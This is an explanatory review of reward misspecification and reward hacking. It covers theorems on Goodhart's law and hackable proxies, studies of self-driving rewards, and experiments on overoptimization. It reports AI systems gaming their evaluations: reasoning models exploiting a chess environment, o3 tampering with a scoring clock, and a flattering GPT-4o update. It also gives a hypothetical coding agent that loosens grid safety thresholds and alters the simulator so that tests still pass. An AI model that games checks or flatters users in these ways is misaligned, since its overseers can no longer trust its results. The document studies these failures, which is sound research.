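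Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a task in a known environment or show that there is none. They chose sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Real tasks aren't random sets of policies, so these results don't show how often designers will meet the problem. They also prove a theorem that may matter more in practice, which is that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. A designer may therefore need to know where the agent will operate before writing the reward.

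If only one policy is acceptable, a reward is easy to write. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives one that is $+1$ when the agent takes the action the desired policy would take and $-1$ otherwise. But to write this reward, a designer must already know the right action in every state.

### Scoring outcomes or scoring actions

That recipe scores the agent's actions, while a reward for reaching the goal scores the result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, borrow two terms from moral philosophy for this difference. They call an outcome-based objective *consequentialist* and an action-based one *deontological*. If $\rho(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to outcome $o$, an outcome-based objective is to maximise

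$$\sum_{o} \rho(o \mid \pi)\, r(o)$$

An agent's actions affect this score only through the outcomes they lead to. Imitation learning is the usual action-based case. If $a^{*}(s)$ is the expert's action in state $s$, a common objective is to maximise the average of

$$\log \pi\big(a^{*}(s) \mid s\big)$$

over the states in the expert's records. What happens after the action doesn't enter the formula at all.

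The designer needs different knowledge for each of the two objectives. To train an agent to get through a maze by imitation, somebody has to know the way, but with an outcome-based reward they only have to recognise the exit. The agent then tries many routes, and training makes the successful ones more likely, including any that nobody had thought of. In Marklund and colleagues' example, a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

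A model trained by imitation can sometimes do better than each of the experts it imitates, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is slightly too strong in claiming that such a model can never exceed the quality of its training data. Suppose there are only two possible actions, and three experts each choose correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. An imitator that always takes the majority's choice will be right about 90% of the time. But it still can't discover an action that none of the experts would take.

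An outcome-based objective leaves the agent free to use bad methods. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent could loosen the thresholds, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both steps would raise its score and make a major blackout more likely. An agent that copied the grid's engineers would have no reason to do either unless the engineers did, but it would also copy their bad habits and might miss better ways to run the grid.

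Many rewards score both the result and the way the system acts. A reward function can depend on the action as well as on what follows, so a designer can reward a car for arriving and also penalise it for changing lanes. Knox and colleagues found many terms like this lane-change penalty in published research.

### Rewards for self-driving cars in published research

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined 10 of the papers in detail, usually with their authors' help, and could calculate how 9 of the 10 reward functions would score particular drives. They proposed eight checks that a designer can run on a reward function before relying on it.

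| Check | What Knox and colleagues found or gave as an example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive, without a guarantee that they are safe? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used such hints, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank pairs of drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
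| Can the agent learn to exploit a loophole? | No disastrous cases, but one car kept to the centre of a race track when other lines were faster |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | Example: passengers' comfort |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Example: a penalty for collisions and another for repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
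| Does the paper fully describe the problem? | Only 1 of 10 did |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning. The hints included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other cars and steering straight. They usually describe sensible driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the 10 papers examined in detail, 8 clearly used hints. None of those 8 explicitly separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints could change the best policy.

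For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crashing car higher.

The third check measures how much risk a reward accepts. Let $G$ be the total reward for a drive, without discounting, and let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

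$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip, loses 150 points if it crashes and earns nothing if it stays parked. A successful trip scores 100, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores $50 - 150 = -100$, so driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of a crash, $p$, is one half. Driving has the higher expected score as long as the car crashes less than once every 15 kilometres on average. A limit of one crash per million kilometres would require a penalty of about 10 million points.

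Knox and colleagues compared the rewards with estimates of how often people crash. To estimate the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17, they multiplied the crash rate for that age group by 37, an earlier estimate of the effect of alcohol. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. Under even the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the teenager and still be acceptable. The estimate for drunk drivers is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the result. One of the nine papers used a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

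One practical argument for a mild penalty is that the car crashes constantly early in training, so a penalty of 10 million points might teach it only to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to the true level as the driving improves. In both cases the final reward still reflects how much risk people would accept.

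Trial and error can hide faults of this kind. The researchers would change the reward, retrain the car and repeat until the driving looked acceptable, which may explain why Knox and colleagues saw no disastrous loopholes. But a reward tuned this way has been tested with only one learning algorithm and one length of training, so a stronger algorithm or a longer run may find policies the designers never saw.

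Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked for a comprehensive way to validate rewards for self-driving cars and found only these eight checks, which people must do by hand. It judged manual checks for whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour impractical in a domain as complicated as driving, and called for automatic tools that would start by generating dangerous traffic situations.

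## Why maximising a proxy fails, and when it provably does not

Training favours the policy with the highest score. A policy can score highly because it is good or because the reward function overrates it, and a wider search has more chances to find an overrated one. Several theorems describe how much harm this can do and when it does none.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose an agent chooses among 100 actions that all have a true value of 0. Its estimate of each value has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 100 averages about 2.5. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so on average it expects about 2.5, and it gets 0. With 10,000 actions the average overestimate is about 3.9, and with a million it is about 4.9.

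Choosing the highest estimate can still be worthwhile if the true values differ. Let $G$ be an action's true value, $\xi$ the error and $M$ the score the agent sees:

$$M = G + \xi$$

If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and both standard normal, then on average half of any high score comes from $\xi$. The highest-scoring of 100 actions has a score of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8, on average. The agent gets half of what it expected, but a random choice would have given it 0 on average.

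### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a paper on monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when somebody relies on them for control. The more familiar wording, about measures that become targets, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

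- *Regressional*: the proxy differs from the goal by some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but somebody nearly nine feet tall may struggle to run.
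- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising one does nothing for the other. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model learns to reward length. Selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with a different goal manipulates the proxy. In machine learning this can be the trained policy itself.

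The models in the 2022 paper were too weak to use adversarial strategies. But in 2025, Maier and colleagues cited reasoning models that often exploited flaws in a chess program's environment to register a win against an opponent they could not otherwise beat.

Regressional errors are the easiest to correct. An agent that knows how large its errors tend to be can shrink its estimates accordingly, halving them in the example above. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they don't appear in ordinary cases.

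### Light and heavy tails

Rare, very large errors largely determine whether a wider search merely disappoints or does harm. Suppose true values are standard normal and the agent's estimates are exactly right for 999 actions in 1,000. For the remaining one, the estimate is too high by between 100 and 1,000,000. If the agent picks the best-looking of 100 actions, there is a 90% chance that none has a faulty estimate, and the overall expected true value of its choice is about 2.3. If it picks the best-looking of 10,000, about ten will have faulty estimates. It will almost certainly choose the one with the largest error, whose true value is about 0 on average, no better than an action picked at random.

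Errors like these are typical of a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which enormous values are rare but not negligible. The normal distribution has light tails, so an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens to the true value $G$ as selection on the score $M$ becomes ever stricter.

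| True values | Errors | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of the true value | The true value keeps rising, though the score very slowly becomes a worse guide among the top options |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent of the true value | The true value rises, then levels off |
| Lighter-tailed than the errors | Power law, independent of the true value | The true value rises, then falls |
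| A specially constructed case | Heaviest-tailed for the worst options | The true value can fall without limit |

In the exponential case, each additional unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor, however large the error already is. Scores of 5 and 50 therefore imply the same distribution of true values. If the average error is 0.1, the expected true value levels off at about 0.90. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart's law because further selection neither raises nor lowers the expected true value. In the *strong* version, further selection lowers it.

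The case in the last row can occur even if the errors average zero and have the same variance for every true value. If the most harmful actions are the ones whose estimates are occasionally wildly wrong, a strict enough selection will pick them.

A high overall correlation between score and true value gives little protection against the harm of selecting too strictly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with heavier-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

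*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the true values have heavier tails than the errors and optimisation stays useful. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance which case applies, and that the strong version is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Not knowing how heavy the tails are doesn't by itself make either case more likely. Their better argument is that a proxy for human preferences leaves many things out, and the error can grow in any of those respects.

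### Leaving something out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which leaving things people value out of an agent's objective must lead to a bad outcome. In the paper's model, people want more of every feature of the world, but the features compete for limited resources. The agent's objective includes only some of them, and the agent eventually raises this objective as far as the resources allow.

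Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue $A$, the quality of engagement $B$, the diversity of content $C$ and the well-being of the community $D$. The true utility and the limit on resources are

$$U = A + B + C + D \qquad\qquad A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100$$

The last two features are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise $A + B$. Suppose it starts with $A = B = 1$ and $C = D = 7$, for a utility of 16. At first, the system gains a lot of revenue and engagement by giving up a little diversity and well-being. Utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four features equal 5. But $A + B$ can still rise, so the system continues until $A$ and $B$ are about 7.1 and $C$ and $D$ are 0. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

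The general theorem covers every objective that rises with the features it mentions and omits at least one other feature. Optimising such an objective will eventually push utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when each extra unit of a feature is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses. The second fails in the recommendation example, where the loss stops at 14.1 because no feature can fall below zero.

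Without that condition, an incomplete objective can be harmless. Suppose utility is $2A + B$, resources limit the total to $A + B \le 10$, and the objective mentions only $A$. Each unit the agent moves from $B$ to $A$ raises utility by 1, no matter how many it has already moved.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the model prevent the loss. If the agent holds the omitted features constant, every gain in a suitably written objective is a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep revising the objective to mention the features that matter most at the time. In the example, the objective should mention revenue and engagement at first, and the designers should stop the system when all four features reach 5. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can respond, and leaves people able to change its objective.

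### Proxies that no search can exploit

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is safe however an agent searches for a high score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed that such proxies hardly exist. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R$, and $J_{\tilde R}(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy $\tilde R$. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

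$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi) < J_{\tilde R}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R}(\pi) > J_{R}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

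This proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic earns 0.5 from the proxy but 1.5 from the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for environments with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because a policy's expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each reward therefore defines one direction in which behaviour improves fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ, some small change in behaviour raises one return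 and lowers the other.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness. The potential-based bonuses discussed earlier pass the test because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Any finite list of policies that behave differently also has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

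The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that is supposed to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, scoring badly on the dishwashing reward but very well on the true reward. That possibility makes the dishwashing reward hackable, though training is very unlikely to find such a policy. The theorem also gives no estimate of how likely hacking is or how much harm it would do. Stronger guarantees need some information about the search or the size of the proxy's error.

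### When to stop optimising

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to derive a stopping rule. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves the point roughly in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a face, then along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy.

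As an analogy, suppose a walker in a walled field wants to go north but follows a compass that points 60° east of north. Each metre across open ground takes the walker half a metre north. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. Each metre south-east along the wall still takes the walker 0.26 metres in the direction the compass points, but also 0.71 metres south.

The stopping rule requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If $\eta_i$ is the point for the policy $\pi_i$ at step $i$ of training, the rule is to stop as soon as

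$$\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\tilde R}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \tilde R \rVert$$

The left-hand side is the gain in the proxy per unit of change in behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if this gain is below the threshold, at least one true reward within the angle $\theta$ would fall, and if it is above, none would. In the field, the threshold is $\sin 60° \approx 0.87$, so the walker continues over open ground, where the gain is 1 per metre, and stops at the wall, where it is 0.26.

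The rule can stop the walker too early. If the wall had run due north, following it would have been ideal. The walker would still have stopped, because the gain would have been only 0.5 per metre and the walker could not rule out that the right direction was 60° to the other side of the compass reading. In small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the designer sets the limit on the angle too low.

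### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A designer may know how well a proxy tracks the true reward in ordinary use without knowing how well it does so everywhere. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as *$r$-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ across the states and actions that a *base policy*, such as the way people usually drive, visits. In ordinary traffic, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes.

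Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when the policy that maximises such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A mediocre result therefore doesn't count, and neither does the failure of a proxy that never tracked the goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

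It also leads to a useful guarantee. Rescale both rewards so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The true reward then splits into a part that follows the proxy and a part $Z$ that is uncorrelated with it:

$$R = r\tilde R + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

A new policy that raises the proxy also raises the part that follows it. Nobody knows what happens to $Z$, but it can't fall far if the new policy visits much the same situations as the old one. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the change in true reward along these lines. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proved this version:

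$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain over the base policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the old one's. It is 0 if the visits are identical, 1 if the new policy visits only half of the old situations, each twice as often, and 4 if it visits only a fifth of them, each five times as often.

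Suppose $r = 0.9$ and the new policy raises the proxy by 0.5. If $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward rises by at least 0.07, but if $\chi^2 = 4$, it could fall by as much as 0.39.

Designers are more likely to have the information needed for this guarantee than for the others. People can estimate $r$ by judging a sample of ordinary behaviour, without imagining what a highly optimised agent might do. But the bound doesn't apply if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does.

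### How much information a safe reward needs

Outcome-based rewards are attractive mainly because they let an agent find new strategies. In a March 2026 paper on such rewards, Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to convey about the true reward to produce one that is safe to give to an extremely capable agent.

A humanoid robot that runs on an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. But a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward, probably with catastrophic results. Let $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the true reward after a capable agent has maximised an arbitrary reward. The safety threshold $V^\dagger$ lies between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and the value of the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the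 true reward.

The designer has to write the reward before the agent learns about its environment. The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments that the designer thinks possible. Let $p$ be the highest attainability of any outcome. If an agent that perfectly maximises the written reward $\hat r$ is to achieve at least $V^\dagger$ on average, then $\hat r$ must carry this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

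$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

The function $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a \,\|\, b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Take a threshold of 0.5, and let $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ be 0.01. The divergence is then

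$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}$$

If the attainability is one in a million, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits.

The divergence is large when good outcomes are hard to pick out from the rest. The factor $1/p$ arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will turn out to be possible, so the reward has to rank good outcomes first whichever outcomes the agent can reach. A designer can patch a reward to exclude any bad outcome that somebody has noticed, but there are too many to exclude beforehand.

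A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them, even though 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes. The figure of one in a million is also optimistic, because an outcome in this theory is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

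The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Two futures for an electricity grid that differ by one line in a log file would have unrelated rewards. If rewards were independent in this way, no reward model could learn from examples. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The formula stays the same, except that $p$ is now the attainability of a whole group.

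They argue that grouping is unlikely to reduce the requirement much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In their calculation, the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so the group is no more attainable than any one member.

This step is doubtful, and much depends on it. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7. Real groups probably lie between these two cases. If no drug can cure a certain disease, none of the futures that contain a cure are attainable. But a broad group such as "the grid keeps running and nobody is hurt" is probably attainable in almost any environment the designer expects. If the requirement were 3.7 bits, this theorem would give little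 reason to think a safe reward is hard to write, though it would not prove that writing one is easy.

The theorem also applies only to a reward that the designer fixes in advance, so it doesn't rule out a safe system that keeps learning what people want.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The safety threshold in the March theorem can lie anywhere within a wide range. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a paper from November, propose a scale with two reference points. The *baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$ is the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with people's preferences. Formally, these events follow the probability distribution with the shortest computer program, independently of the true reward. An agent's performance $V$ is *$\eta$-catastrophic*,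 for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

In a simple grid environment in the paper, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance is 0.5-catastrophic if it is 3.9 or less. A robot that breaks a vase performs only slightly below the baseline.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the scale with the computer game Minecraft, where a player who has spent a long time building a city brings in an AI agent to help. In the orthogonal case, the world contains random blocks or only air, so the city is gone. The worst possible case would be lower still. For a player with a phobia of spiders, it might be a city where every building looks like a spider. Only a malicious agent would build that, but a misaligned agent might destroy the city as a side effect of pursuing something else. Comparing an agent's result with the best possible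 one wouldn't distinguish either case from that of an agent that merely builds slowly.

The definition averages over everything the designer is uncertain about, which can hide a rare disaster. In the grid environment, a design that achieves 9.5 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise would average 8.55. This is above the baseline, so the design would count as beneficial even though it would destroy everything of value one time in ten.

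The November paper gives a reason to doubt another of the March theorem's assumptions, that the true reward is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. It points out that people want oxygen, which Earth has, because they evolved there.

### Policies that do not maximise their objective

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not what a trained agent pursues. Reward changes the network during training by strengthening whatever led to it, and the result may be a collection of habits unrelated to reward as such. If so, a theorem about perfect maximisers may not describe any real system, though the results above differ in how much optimisation they assume.

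| Result | Optimisation it assumes |
|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues: almost every proxy is hackable | A search that tends to move towards higher proxy scores |
| Karwowski and colleagues: when to stop | A path along which the proxy rises by smaller and smaller amounts |
| Liu and colleagues: lower bound for correlated proxies | None, but the policy must keep to what the base policy sometimes does |
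| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: omitted features | An agent that eventually raises its objective as far as possible |
| Marklund and colleagues: information in a safe reward | A perfect maximiser that knows its environment |

Turner's objection therefore matters most for the last two. Marklund and colleagues concede part of it, acknowledging that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the network, and that a frozen network doesn't explicitly optimise anything while people use it, though it might behave as if it did.

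Maier and colleagues agree that trained systems don't maximise their objectives, but think this makes matters worse. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on all the situations a system will meet. Let $f^*$ be the best possible model, $f_{\text{class}}$ the best model the network can represent, $f_{\text{data}}$ the network's best fit to the training data, and $\hat f$ the model that training produces. The shortfall then splits into three parts:

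$$\mathcal{L}(\hat f) - \mathcal{L}(f^*) = \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\hat f) - \mathcal{L}(f_{\text{data}})}_{\text{optimisation error}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(f_{\text{data}}) - \mathcal{L}(f_{\text{class}})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(f_{\text{class}}) - \mathcal{L}(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best fit, estimation error because the data are limited or unrepresentative, and approximation error because the network is limited in size. Maier and colleagues argue that none of these errors is ever zero in practice, so even a perfectly written objective would not produce exactly the intended system.

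This is true, but the three errors affect the risk differently. Optimisation error and approximation error tend to keep the score below its maximum, which can help when the objective is wrong. Maier and colleagues' own proposals rely on this by recommending stopping training early or restricting what the model can represent. Estimation error is more worrying because it changes the objective itself, as it did for the CoinRun agent that learned to move right.

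Turner's objection thus weakens the prediction that an agent will pursue a badly written objective to a catastrophic extreme. But a policy that doesn't maximise the wrong objective isn't necessarily any closer to the true one, and it may pursue a goal that nobody wrote down or thought to check.

Better training can also remove whatever protection comes from imperfect optimisation. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot whose performance improved so suddenly and so much when an algorithm discovered cartwheels that the simulator broke. Some systems also search for a high score while people are using them, for instance by writing 100 answers and returning the one a scoring model rates highest. The selection effect then applies in full, even if the network that wrote the answers has never learned to pursue a high score.

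## Experiments on misspecified rewards, from small simulations to current agents

Theorems can show when a faulty objective might do harm, but only experiments can show whether trained systems exploit the fault. Researchers say a system is *reward hacking* when it scores well on a proxy in a way that fails the true objective. The boat that circled in a lagoon is the classic case. Later experiments systematically varied the fault and the strength of the agent, first in simulations and then with language models.

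### Stronger agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a faulty reward. They used simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards for these simulations, of three kinds. A reward with the wrong weights includes everything that matters but gives some of it too little importance. One with the wrong concept replaces the intended measure with a different one, such as speed instead of journey time. One with the wrong scope covers too small an area, as when a city monitors traffic only on highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets.

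The researchers trained networks of different sizes on each faulty reward, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored the trained policies on the true reward.

| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Kind of fault | Did larger networks earn less true reward? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
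| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Weights | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth flying | Weights | No | No |
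| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost to the patient | Concept | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic simulations, the network controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. Smaller networks merged the car, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks kept it stopped on the ramp. Suppose the 20 cars on the highway can drive at 100 km/h if the car stays on the ramp, and all 21 drive at 90 km/h if it merges. Keeping it on the ramp raises the average speed of all 21 cars from 90 to about 95 km/h, but its passengers never reach their destination.

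The sudden drops are the most worrying result, because someone testing gradually larger networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a policy that people had already checked. Each detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

Training time mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the true reward when the proxy gave smooth flying too little weight, but longer training on a proxy of this type eventually did. In most of the simulations, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even where reward hacking occurred.

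The insulin result is less convincing. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the true reward as the patient's costs, at \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin. Although some patients would choose the cheaper treatment, others would surely prefer the safer one, and the larger networks did better for them.

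### Quality that rises and then falls

Developers often train language models to score well on a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between answers to predict which answer they would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as a language model gets higher scores from such a network. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

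They then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, where the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. To measure how far either method had moved from the original language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$ between the two, which for best-of-n is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gold score followed these curves:

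$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2$, which takes about 148 answers, and is 1 standard deviation higher than at the start. With 60,000 answers, the gain has shrunk to about 0.66 standard deviations, while the reward model's score has kept rising.

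The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation against the reward model and did not overoptimise more. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results, but the OpenAI researchers compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and both models began with similar training. Pan and colleagues' larger networks could carry out strategies that the smaller ones never found.

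The fall in quality also means that the reward model's errors were worse than independent, light-tailed noise. But the experiment used a neural network in place of human judgement, so the curves may look different with real people.

Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality using GPT-4's judgments and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that researchers still lack a precise law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve.

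### Flattery and impossible tests

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. People often like agreement, so their ratings were a poor proxy for whether an answer helped them. OpenAI's routine pre-release tests had not caught the problem.

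Coding agents can exploit a different proxy because their work is usually checked for correctness with software tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that models such as OpenAI's o3 cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives the example of these models tampering with the clock that a scoring program relied on.

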